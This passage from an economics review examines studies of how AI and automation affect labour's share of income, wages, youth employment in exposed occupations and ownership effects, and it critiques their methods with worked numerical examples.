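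They then fitted a model of firms' automation decisions to the data for 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, cheaper capital explains most of the fall in labour's share and nearly all of the rise in the largest firms' share of sales. In retail, access to more customers and the growth of high-markup firms explain 90 per cent of the rise in concentration but only 20 per cent of the fall in labour's share.

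The model also addresses the objection that low labour shares at factories usually rebound within a few years. Its firms automate while their sales are expanding, and Hubmer and Restrepo report that the model reproduces these temporary dips. However, it includes only two causes, cheaper capital and access to more customers, and divides the whole decline between them. If imports or weaker unions lowered labour's share, the model would count their effect as part of one of these two. It therefore makes automation a plausible explanation for the pattern across firms, but doesn't measure how much of the decline automation caused.

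A regression on AI adoption that counts every firm equally mostly estimates the effect on small and medium-sized firms. An estimate of no change in labour's share at the typical adopter could therefore be correct even if a few very large adopters pulled down the sector's share.

### Comparing areas of the United States

Studies of local areas combine adopters, their rivals and any firms that closed, so they avoid the double counting described at the start of this section, at least when the competitors are in the same area. Two studies do this for 722 American commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They measure jobs, not labour's share, and mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT.

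Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, measure AI adoption from 2000 to 2020 by the growth of occupations whose job adverts most often ask for machine-learning and data-analysis software. An area booming for other reasons may hire more programmers and more workers of other kinds, so they use a shift-share instrument. It predicts each area's AI growth from its earlier mix of industries and the national growth of AI jobs in each industry. They find that AI reduced employment in more exposed areas relative to less exposed ones, in both services and manufacturing.

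The measure is a weak point. Yueling Huang of the International Monetary Fund notes that the 19 occupations cover essentially every computing and mathematical job except actuary. People in those jobs often build AI that is used elsewhere, and much of their work is unrelated to AI.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues' model makes clear why the effect on jobs could have gone either way. With wages fixed, jobs rise if

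(α × ln π + γ) ÷ (1 − α) > 1

where α is the part of income that pays for tasks, π is the wage divided by the cost of AI for the same work, and γ is any general boost AI gives to productivity. Let α be 0.5 and γ zero. If AI costs half as much as a worker, the left side is 0.69 and jobs fall. If it costs a third as much, the left side is 1.10 and jobs rise, because the industry expands enough to outweigh the lost tasks. Ordinary workers' share of the industry's income falls in both cases. (The model counts AI specialists' pay as part of the cost of AI.)

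Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, uses firms' own reports of AI use from 2010 to 2021. An area is highly exposed to AI if many of its people work in industries where American firms had adopted technologies such as machine learning, machine vision or voice recognition. For the instrument, Huang replaces American adoption rates with European ones and uses each area's mix of industries in 1990, before the internet could have shaped it. Huang also controls for robots and import competition, and checks that AI exposure doesn't predict changes in jobs and wages between 1980 and 2010.

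Huang estimates that in areas with one standard deviation more AI exposure, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.98 percentage points and the average wage by 2.3 per cent, relative to other areas. If about 60 per cent of people have jobs, payroll per resident fell by roughly 4 per cent. Labour's share fell only if value added per resident fell by less than payroll did, and Huang's local estimates don't include value added.

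Neither study can measure the effect on the whole country, because comparing areas cancels out any change common to all of them. Suppose AI displaces 3 per cent of jobs in a highly exposed area and 1 per cent in a less exposed one of the same size, but also makes the country richer, which creates some jobs everywhere. Comparing the two areas leaves out the job gains common to both.

| Jobs created everywhere | High-exposure area | Low-exposure area | Gap between them | Country |
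|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3% | −1% | −2 points | −2% |
| 2% | −1% | +1% | −2 points | 0% |
| 4% | +1% | +3% | −2 points | +2% |

A comparison of areas can estimate only the gap between them. That gap is the same in every row, so the estimate is consistent with a national loss, a national gain or no change.

To estimate the national effect, Huang built a model of many regions that trade with one another and set it to reproduce the local estimates exactly. In the model, one more AI-adopting firm per thousand changes the share of the US population in work by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, and the average wage by between −0.8 and +1.0 per cent, depending on how much money AI saves. Displacement dominates when savings are small, but both jobs and wages rise when AI cuts costs by 27 per cent, which is near the top of the range Huang considers realistic, even though the local comparison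 is negative at every level of savings.

National output rises by 2.3 to 5.5 per cent in these scenarios, and it grows more than payroll in every one. If 60 per cent of people are employed and the labour share starts at 60 per cent, the share would drop to about 58 per cent at both ends of the range. So the model leaves open whether AI creates or destroys jobs but implies a lower labour share either way.

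The sizes of these effects are hard to believe, though. At the end of 2025, about 170 in every thousand American businesses used AI. If each additional business per thousand had raised output by even 2.3 per cent, the economy would have grown to several times its size. The estimates are probably this large because the model attributes large gaps between areas to tiny differences in measured adoption. The finding that the effects depend on cost savings is more credible than any of the estimated sizes.

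### Gains in exposed sectors

More recent data on American sectors suggest that AI has increased employment. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, compare the same industry in different states. The oil industry in Texas employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the one in Oklahoma, so AI can do more of the work in one than in the other. They measure this exposure to AI from the jobs each industry had before the pandemic, and control for anything that affected a whole state or industry in a given year. The data, for 2017 to 2024, come from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 95 per cent of US employers.

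In an article on the study, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure to AI had raised a sector's output by about 10 per cent, employment by 3.9 per cent and the total wage bill by 4.8 per cent. Employment rose where AI needs a person to work with it, but where AI can do the task alone, employment didn't change significantly and the total wage bill fell slightly.

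Makridis and Johnston measure the wage bill, not labour's share, which they infer from the gap between the growth of wages and output. They put the fall in the share at "five percentage points", but they appear to have confused points with per cent. If the wage bill grows by 4.8 per cent and output by 10 per cent, the labour share of 60 per cent that they assume falls to 57.2 per cent (60 × 1.048 ÷ 1.10), a drop of 2.8 points. Their other headline figure, that workers receive 29 cents of each extra dollar of output, does follow from the estimates (0.6 × 4.8 ÷ 10).

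Both figures depend heavily on the estimate for output, which the working paper's abstract gives as 7 per cent instead of 10. With 7 per cent and the same estimate for the wage bill, the labour share would fall by 1.2 points and workers would receive 41 cents of each extra dollar. The output figure is also adjusted for prices. If exposed sectors cut their prices more than the same industries did in other states, their income rose by less than their output, and the fall in labour's share was even smaller.

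The timing of the gains also casts doubt on whether AI caused them. They began in 2021, which Makridis and Johnston attribute to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Few companies could have used such tools widely by then, and in 2021 offices were also adapting to remote work and the economy was recovering from the pandemic. An industry that employed more programmers and writers in one state than in another may have done better there for those reasons.

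In a later paper, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels measure AI use instead of exposure. They find stronger output growth after 2020 in state-level industries whose workers reported more AI use in 2025 and early 2026, and imprecisely estimated gains in employment. They describe the result as a correlation, and the output pattern disappears when they use the Census Bureau's survey of businesses by industry alone. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations within industries and links high exposure to 4.9 per cent lower wages, with no detectable change in employment. If that is right, payroll fell for the most exposed jobs while it rose in the most exposed sectors.

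Both results can be true if exposed sectors also hired people for other work. Makridis and Johnston find the job gains only in states where workers often changed employers before AI arrived, which fits that explanation.

### Income that moves to AI suppliers

Even a study that covers every firm in a sector misses income that leaves the sector. For example, when an insurer replaces clerks with AI, it pays an AI supplier outside the insurance sector, which may pass most of that money on to a company that owns data centres.

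Suppose the insurer, like the firm in the earlier example, pays 4 a year for AI to do work that would otherwise cost 6 in wages. The AI company pays its own staff 1 and pays the data-centre owner 3 for computing. The data-centre owner pays its staff 0.3. To keep the example simple, suppose it buys nothing from other firms.

| | Value added | Payroll | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer before AI | 100 | 60 | 60% |
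| Insurer after | 96 | 54 | 56.3% |
| AI company | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Data-centre owner | 3 | 0.3 | 10% |
| All three after | 100 | 55.3 | 55.3% |

The insurer's accounts show a fall of 3.7 points in labour's share, but labour's share of the combined income has fallen by 4.7 points. In the formula at the start of this section, the extra point is reallocation towards a firm with a very low labour share. The AI company's accounts don't show it either, because that company pays all of its value added to staff and so has a labour share of 100 per cent. Most of the income that used to pay clerks now goes to the owner of the data centre.

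If an insurer in Milan uses AI that runs in a data centre in Virginia, part of the resulting fall in labour's share appears in American statistics, in a sector that may have automated nothing. A study of Italian firms would therefore understate the fall. Comparisons of American areas have the same problem, because the areas that use AI are often not the ones that host data centres.

Spending on AI is so far too small to change the results of existing studies much. The median American company in the survey of financial executives planned to spend about 300 dollars per employee on AI in 2026. If a company's value added is 150,000 dollars per employee, that is 0.2 per cent of value added. Heavy users spend far more, and for them the gap between the effect recorded in the firm's accounts and the total effect could grow quickly.

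Economists can't yet trace spending on AI through official statistics. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI, and therefore estimates its effects indirectly from each industry's inputs and output. An insurer's payment for AI is recorded among its other purchases, so researchers have to guess how much of it ends up as someone's pay.

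## Wages and skill: whose pay rises and whose falls

At the ten-person firm that automated and kept its staff, average pay rose by 10 per cent even though labour's share of income fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that whole economies work the same way, and that a further fall in labour's share would raise the average wage in all twelve rich countries they studied.

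Average pay can rise while many people's pay falls. Economists who group workers by education, job or age disagree about who gains and who loses from AI.

### The share at which wages are highest

Average hourly pay equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls by 1 per cent, pay rises only if output per hour rises by more than 1 per cent. Autor and Kausik imagine a range of technologies that differ in labour's share. Workers receive nothing if their share is zero, but if it is very high, machines do so little that output, and therefore pay, may be low. Pay may therefore peak between these extremes, where a 1 per cent lower share raises output per hour by 1 per cent.

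They prove that the location of this peak depends only on capital per hour of work, provided the economy has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. With constant returns, output per hour and pay depend only on capital per hour and the technology. The technology that maximises pay therefore depends only on capital per hour.

To find out which side of the peak real economies are on, Autor and Kausik fitted a standard production function to data from before generative AI, covering the United States from 1954 to 2019 and Japan and ten European countries from 1995. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in labour's share in the United States (from 60 to 59.4 per cent, say) raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The American share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year over the period, which on this estimate added 0.24 per cent a year to wages, or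 15.7 per cent of real wage growth. Among the countries studied, the estimated effect is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark.

Autor and Kausik's estimates imply that American pay peaks at a labour share of roughly 22 per cent, though they do not give this figure themselves. The calculation assumes that labour's share averaged 62 per cent, in which case their American result corresponds to about 180 dollars of capital per hour worked. It is hard to believe that American workers would earn most if nearly four-fifths of income went to capital.

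The cause is the unit of measurement. In the simplest version of their formula, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, output per hour is

y = A × k^(1 − λ)

where k is capital per hour, λ is labour's share and A is productivity. To see what automation does, they lower λ and hold A fixed. But when k equals 1, output is A whatever the share. The formula therefore assumes that all technologies are equally productive when an hour of work has one unit of capital, and that unit could be a cent, a dollar or a thousand dollars. The table shows what happens in an economy with 180 dollars of capital per hour when labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

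| Unit of capital | k | Output per hour | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +166% | +122% |
| Dollars | 180 | +68% | +40% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −16% | −30% |

The machines and workers are the same in every row. Re-estimating the elasticity of substitution in the new units would not solve the problem, because with American capital in thousands of dollars, a falling labour share lowers pay at any elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, the range that Autor and Kausik cite from other studies. They converted yen and kroner to euros to make the countries comparable, but that only gives the European countries and Japan the same arbitrary unit. The 15.7 per cent and the result for the twelve countries are artefacts of counting capital in dollars and euros, although the theorem is sound and a falling labour share can raise wages.

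### Competition and constant returns

The argument also assumes competition. If every firm raised its prices by 9 per cent and left pay unchanged, as the firm whose rival closed did in the earlier example, labour's share would fall and workers' real pay would drop by about 8 per cent. Autor and Kausik accept that a fall in the share caused by market power would lower wages. However, they calculate their figure for the United States as if the entire fall since 1954 came from technology or capital accumulation, while research on markups and bargaining power attributes much of it to other causes.

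The assumptions of constant returns and perfect competition are weakest for software, the technology that prompted the argument. Constant returns are a reasonable assumption for a restaurant chain, which can double its output by opening identical branches. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so the size of the economy matters as well as capital per hour. Perfect competition is also impossible, because a company that charged only the cost of one more copy would never recover the cost of writing the program.

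### Why robots and AI may affect different people

Minniti and colleagues base their predictions about skill on the idea that new capital replaces some workers and complements others. Suppose a factory employs packers and design engineers. A packing robot takes over the packers' tasks, and because packing is now cheaper, the factory sells more and may need more engineers. AI that does design calculations instead takes over some of the engineers' tasks, and if the factory brings out more products as a result, it may need more packers. In this model, robots widen the pay gap between the two groups and AI narrows it, though how much the complementary group gains depends on how easily firms can substitute one input for another.

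Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several measures of exposure and found increasing agreement among them that high-wage jobs are the most exposed. In rich countries, 8.5 per cent of women's jobs are highly exposed, compared with 3.9 per cent of men's.

AI's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as on how exposed the job is. If AI takes over a bookkeeper's data entry, the remaining work requires more judgement, so fewer people can do it and those who can may earn more. If AI takes over the judgement instead, more people qualify for the job, and pay falls even if employment grows.

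In experiments with generative AI, inexperienced and weaker workers tend to gain most on simple tasks, while results on complex tasks are mixed. But some of the novices' gains may come from pasting in AI output unchanged, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, and an employer may not need to pay a novice to do that.

### Education in Europe, job type in China

Minniti and colleagues tested their prediction with the data on AI patents in European regions for 2010 to 2017, the years when they could divide labour's share by workers' education. They estimated the effect of AI patents on each education group's share of regional income and its share of jobs. Subtracting the effect on job share from the effect on income share gives the implied effect on the group's pay, at a given level of output per worker. The table shows their estimates converted into the effect of doubling a region's AI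 patents per worker.

| Education | Share of regional income | Share of jobs | Implied pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −2.1% | −0.1% (not significant) | −2.0% |
| Medium | −2.3% | +0.1% (not significant) | −2.3% |
| Low | −1.4% | +0.8% | −2.2% |

Minniti and colleagues conclude that highly and moderately educated workers lose most, mainly through lower pay, while a small rise in employment softens the loss for the least educated. But their results imply that pay falls by about the same proportion in all three groups. The least educated appear to lose less only because the low-skill share of jobs rises, and that rise is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Minniti and colleagues also hold output per worker constant, so these figures do not show that anyone's pay actually fell. If AI raised output per worker, pay may have risen, but by less than it otherwise would have.

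The gap between the income losses of highly educated and least educated workers is about as large as its margin of error. The gap is much clearer when Minniti and colleagues control for how concentrated AI patenting is within and between regions. The elasticity is then −0.044 for highly educated workers and −0.011 for the least educated, and the latter is no longer statistically significant. This gives some support to the prediction that AI hurts educated workers more, but the result depends on which controls the regression includes.

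In China, the workers with the most technical skills seem to gain. Zhu and colleagues studied listed companies between 2008 and 2022 and found that one standard deviation more AI mentions went with about 8 per cent more technical and research staff. The number of staff in production, sales, marketing and finance did not change significantly, so their share of the workforce fell by about 0.8 percentage points.

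The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they define skill differently. The European data count a company accountant with a degree as high-skill, while Zhu and colleagues class all finance staff in their Chinese data as low-skill. AI could raise demand for the few people who build it while lowering pay for the many graduates whose work it does. That would produce a negative result for educated workers in the European study and a positive one for technical staff in the Chinese study.

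Zhu and colleagues also found that one standard deviation more AI goes with a rise of 0.24 percentage points in ordinary employees' pay as a share of revenue, and with no rise for executives. But executives' pay is such a small part of revenue that even a large raise would barely register in percentage points. In proportional terms, the rise is about 1.5 per cent for ordinary staff and 0.7 per cent for executives, and the difference is within the margin of error. Like Zeng and Zhao's similar result for the AI pilot zones, this one concerns the total paid to each group, so the gain for ordinary staff may come from more people on the payroll, not from raises.

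### Tasks inside American firms

The European and Chinese studies both treat all workers in a group as equally affected. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) instead measured exposure task by task. They used résumés to identify the employees who built AI systems at each American firm between 2010 and 2023, and a language model to extract what those systems did. They then compared the wording of each application with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. If a bank's engineers built a fraud-detection system, for example, tasks such as reviewing suspicious transactions would count as exposed at that bank, but not at a bank without such a system.

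Firms wanted less of the work that their AI could do. When a task was one standard deviation more exposed to a firm's AI, the firm sought the related skills 2 per cent less in its job adverts. This estimate compares tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, so a general decline in a firm's hiring cannot explain it.

Whether a job disappears depends on how its exposure to AI is spread across its tasks. A basic customer-service chatbot can do a little of everything a call-centre worker does, which leaves the worker no other task to switch to. A system that files expense reports takes one chore from a manager, who can spend the time on work that AI can't do. Hampole and colleagues measured both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how far that exposure is concentrated in a few of them. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's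 share of the firm's employment by 14.5 per cent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by 7.5 per cent.

Within firms, well-paid occupations (near the 90th percentile of pay) that were highly exposed to AI lost about 3.1 per cent of employment relative to the least exposed. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in such jobs, so across the economy these occupations slightly increased their share of employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2 per cent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation also lost share, even though AI could do little of the work, because restaurants rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

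Hampole and colleagues used the same instrument as Babina and colleagues, the supply of AI graduates, so their results apply mainly to firms that hire people to build AI. If firms that only buy AI subscriptions do not grow in the same way, the losses in exposed jobs would remain.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest warning about a particular group since generative AI arrived comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that by June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. The first version of the study, in August 2025, put the gap at 13 per cent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16 per cent in November 2025.

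Those three figures overstate how fast the gap has grown, because the first two come from regressions that control for changes at each firm and the third is a simple comparison. By simple comparison, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divided them into fifths. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three, a relative fall of about 19 per cent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 per cent.

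Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, but a gap in hiring rates between exposed and other jobs opened after 2022. Employment losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. One standard deviation more of this use, measured from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, was associated with about 10 per cent lower employment at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakened steadily with age. Where people used AI mainly to help with their work, employment at ages 41 to 49 was 2.4 per cent higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge that graduates bring and complements what people learn on the job.

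Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and report several that weaken the case that AI is responsible. Controlling for the proportion of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Graduates may have done worse for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces textbook knowledge, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect, so that effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

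The timing is ambiguous too. In the first months of the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't explain them.

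The ADP figures also overstate the national change. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Bureau weighted its 2024 survey account for some of the difference.

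Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared young workers in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. In employers' administrative records, the relative fall was 16 per cent by the end of 2025. In a household survey that runs to September 2026, it was 12 per cent. The survey estimate shrank to an insignificant 2 per cent when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

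The comparison with earlier downturns is the most serious challenge to blaming AI. Young workers' relative employment in the same industries fell by about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after that of 2008–09, before generative AI was available. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those years, whereas recently their employment has held up. The recent fall among young workers is also unusually large for a period without a recession.

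A general slowdown in hiring can produce such a pattern, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research to this effect. Suppose a profession employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, and each year it hires 25 new graduates aged 22 while 25 workers turn 26 and leave the age group. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, the group shrinks to 80 within four years, though nobody has lost a job and the number of 45-year-olds is unchanged. Jobs that people enter at 18 would show a smaller fall in this age group, because many of the workers were hired before the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

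Young people may also be finding work elsewhere. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2 per cent. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees, even when it counted those who wanted a job but were not looking for one. A graduate who takes a job in a café instead of a bank adds to the ADP gap without raising the unemployment rate.

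Evidence on firms that use AI is less alarming than evidence on occupations exposed to it. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces did, and entry-level employment grew at the American firms that spent the most on AI.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on labour's share so far would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall in that exposed group equals about 1 per cent of all jobs. If those workers earn 70 per cent of average pay and the firms' income is unchanged, a labour share of 60 per cent would fall by about half a percentage point.

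### Higher average pay without a raise

When a firm stops hiring juniors, its average pay rises. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and employs six experienced people on 7 each and four juniors on 4.5 each, so its payroll is 60 and average pay is 6. Two juniors leave, and the firm uses AI for their work instead of replacing them. Payroll falls to 51 for eight people, so average pay rises about 6 per cent, to about 6.4, although no one got a raise. If the AI costs nothing, labour's share falls from 60 to 51 per cent. Hiring engineers also raises the average, so a study that reports higher average wages at firms that adopt AI may show only that they employ different people.

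One remedy is to follow individuals, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly separated people who stayed with the same firm from new recruits. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure. Both differences are small compared with the gap in employment, but base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in exposed occupations.

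Azar and colleagues found the reverse: lower pay with no change in employment. Edlich and Slok (2026) found the same in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated a pay loss of 6.7 per cent in those where people use Claude most. They found the largest losses among the lowest paid and no significant effect on top earners, which contradicts the prediction that AI narrows pay gaps.

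The study's estimate of a 24.3 per cent fall in pay for service workers is too large to be credible as an effect of AI within about two years. Few service occupations use Claude heavily, so the estimate probably rests on a handful of them. Changes in staff could also distort it, because the study compares average pay in each occupation, not the pay of the same people over time. If experienced workers left and newcomers replaced them, the average would fall even if nobody took a pay cut.

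## Who owns the firm: state, private and institutional owners

Owners decide whether to buy a machine, whom to keep afterwards and what to pay them. At the ten-person firm that automated, labour's share fell much further if the owners laid off two people than if they kept everyone. If the staff had received 60 per cent of the extra income, their share would not have changed.

Owners want different things from a firm. A government may want jobs as well as profit, and may find dismissals politically awkward. A private equity firm, which buys companies to sell them a few years later, mainly wants a higher resale price. An investment fund with shares in several rival employers gains if those employers don't compete for workers by raising wages. Pak (2026) reports that private equity firms now control $6 trillion in assets, and that active owners increasingly change how companies work, including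 the technology they use, instead of only supervising managers.

Most research on ownership covers robots, office software and patents from before generative AI, and much of it measures jobs or pay rather than labour's share of income.

### State-owned firms in China

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share*, Xue and colleagues compared state-owned and non-state-owned Chinese listed companies. The positive association between AI patents and the payroll-to-revenue ratio was more significant among the non-state-owned firms. They suggest that these firms face more competition and adjust more flexibly when they adopt AI.

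However, a more significant effect is not necessarily a larger one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coefficient is 0.004 for private firms, with a standard error of 0.001, and 0.003 for state-owned firms, with a standard error of 0.002. Only the private estimate is statistically significant, because it is four standard errors from zero while the state-owned estimate is one and a half. But the difference between the two is 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.0022, so chance could easily explain it. A smaller group of firms gives a less precise estimate, so an uneven split between private and state-owned firms can produce this pattern even if AI has the same effect on both. Xue and colleagues would need to test the difference itself, and they don't mention doing so.

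Job protection suggests the opposite result, that AI would raise labour's share more at state-owned firms. Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, note that these firms often still shield their employees from displacement, although reforms in the 1990s ended lifetime employment. Rural migrants benefit less, because China's household registration system keeps many of them out of state jobs. Suppose a firm with value added of 100 and a payroll of 60 spends 12 on engineers for an AI project, which raises value added to 115 and makes clerks who cost 6 redundant. Labour's share would be 62.6 per cent at a state-owned firm that keeps the clerks and 57.4 per cent at a private firm that dismisses them. AI would raise the share more at private firms only if they hired enough extra skilled workers, or raised those workers' pay enough,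 to outweigh the dismissals.

Xue and colleagues also find a stronger association in places with fewer trade union organisations. They reason that firms there can replace routine workers with skilled ones more easily. But they count union organisations without adjusting for the number of workers, so the measure probably reflects the size of the local economy as well as union strength.

Robots may also affect pay inside private and state-owned firms differently. *Automation and the Intra-firm Inequality* finds that robots widened the pay gap between managers and ordinary employees at Chinese listed companies, and widened it more at those not owned by the state. It attributes the wider gap to managers being compensated for risk and sharing in the extra profits. But another Chinese study, *何以缩小企业薪酬差距* ("How to narrow pay gaps in firms"), finds that industrial automation narrows the gap. Neither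 result shows what happened to labour's share, because managers' pay also counts as labour income.

State-owned firms account for more than 80 per cent of the change in labour's share of income in Chinese manufacturing, according to calculations by Junsen Zhang, Qi Yu and Kang Zhou. Their study, summarised in KeAi's *Changes in Labor Income Share of China* (2025), used surveys and tax records of manufacturers. Labour's share of the sector's income fell between 1998 and 2007, mainly because of firms whose own labour share fell while they gained market share.

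They did not study automation, and the timing suggests another cause, because the state sector was recovering from the mass lay-offs of the 1990s reforms. If a factory with value added of 100 and a payroll of 70 sheds surplus staff costing 20, its labour share falls from 70 to 50 per cent without any new machines. In studies of robots in Chinese industry that start around 2000, this restructuring could look like an effect of technology, even with firm fixed effects.

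### Investors who own rival employers

Large investors often hold shares in several companies that hire from the same pool of workers. Economists call this common ownership. *From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) argues that it gives companies an extra reason to automate.

When a large employer hires one more person, it pushes up the local wage slightly, and has to pay the higher wage to all its staff. Other employers in the area have to pay more as well. A company normally ignores their extra cost, but it has a reason to count part of it if its shareholders also own those employers. With one such rival, the cost of labour that guides the company's decisions in the model is

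W = w + b × L + λ × b × R

where w is the wage, b is the amount by which one more hire raises it, L is the company's workforce, R is the rival's workforce and λ is the weight the company gives to the rival's profit relative to its own.

Suppose the wage is 20 dollars an hour, one more hire raises it by one cent, the company employs 300 people and its rival employs 500. Without common owners, λ is zero and an extra hour of work costs the company 23 dollars (20 + 3). If λ is 0.2, it costs 24 dollars (20 + 3 + 1). A machine that does the same work for 23.50 dollars is therefore worth using only in the second case. If the rival hires in a different area, the company's hiring doesn't affect the rival's wages, so common ownership adds nothing to this cost.

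Emmens and colleagues tested this with 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010. Suppose one investor owns 5 per cent of a carmaker, another owns 5 per cent of a toolmaker, and the two companies have plants in the same area. When the investors merge, the companies have a common owner. Such mergers mostly result from consolidation among banks and asset managers, so a carmaker's plans for its factories are unlikely to have caused them.

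The sample consists of 1,923 listed American companies with patents, followed between 1990 and 2012. After a typical merger that gave a company common owners with local rivals, its chance of applying for at least one automation patent in a given year rose by 22.7 percentage points, about half the sample average of 43.1 per cent. Companies that gained common owners only with employers in other areas showed no significant change. Other kinds of patent did not become more common. The additional automation patents covered production methods, not products such as robot vacuum cleaners, which fits the idea that the companies wanted to save labour.

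These patents, like the AI patents in other studies, record inventions, not their use, and some are probably misclassified. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann classified them by their wording. Their method labels more than half of the patents in the data as automation, and one of the published examples is a hair dye applicator. In tests on new patents, it wrongly labelled about 23 per cent of the non-automation patents as automation.

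Job growth slowed as well, but this result fits the theory less well. Emmens and colleagues estimate that the mergers turned average annual employment growth of about 15 per cent into a decline of about 9 per cent. If that lasted for the six years they follow, companies would end up with about a quarter of the jobs they would otherwise have had (0.80^6 = 0.26). It is hard to believe that a merger between two minority shareholders could have such a large effect. Annual job growth in the data has a standard deviation of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so a year in which employment more than triples is only one standard deviation above the average. A few such cases may have distorted the estimate.

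The estimated slowdown was also about as large when the companies hired in different areas. It was not statistically significant in that group, but the group included only 267 cases, compared with 764 for companies with local rivals. The difference in significance therefore does not show that competition for local workers caused the slowdown, and the Chinese comparison has the same problem. Emmens and colleagues acknowledge that common owners might reduce employment in other ways, such as by weakening competition for customers.

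The two groups may also differ in size. A company with plants across the country will almost always share an area with a company in the other investor's portfolio, so the companies that share no area are probably smaller and may automate less for that reason.

Another doubt is how the owners' interests affect decisions in the factory. The model assumes that managers consider what their shareholders earn from other companies. The study infers this from the companies' behaviour, without direct evidence that investors ask for fewer hires or more machines.

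Emmens and colleagues did not measure labour's share. Their equations do imply a formula for it:

labour share = ν × (1 − I) × w ÷ W

where I is the fraction of tasks that machines do and ν measures returns to scale. If ν is 0.9 and machines do 30 per cent of the tasks, the company in the example has a labour share of 54.8 per cent without common owners. With common owners and 32 per cent of tasks automated, it has a share of 51.0 per cent. But the share would drop to 52.5 per cent even with no more automation, because the company holds back hiring and the gap between the wage and what a worker adds to output widens. A lower labour share at companies with common owners would therefore not be enough to show that automation had caused it.

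### Buyouts and new technology

In a leveraged buyout, a private equity firm buys a company largely with borrowed money. In *Private equity and workers' career paths*, Agrawal and Tambe (2016) studied whether the technology that new owners bring in helps the company's workers. They analysed a random tenth of the résumés that about 23 million Americans had posted on a job site by 2010.

After a private equity buyout, companies hired about 3 to 7 per cent more information technology staff per year, with larger increases after 2003. People working at a company when it was bought later spent 88 per cent of their time in work, compared with 82 per cent for other workers. The gap was still 6 to 8 percentage points when Agrawal and Tambe compared people with similar education, occupations and employers.

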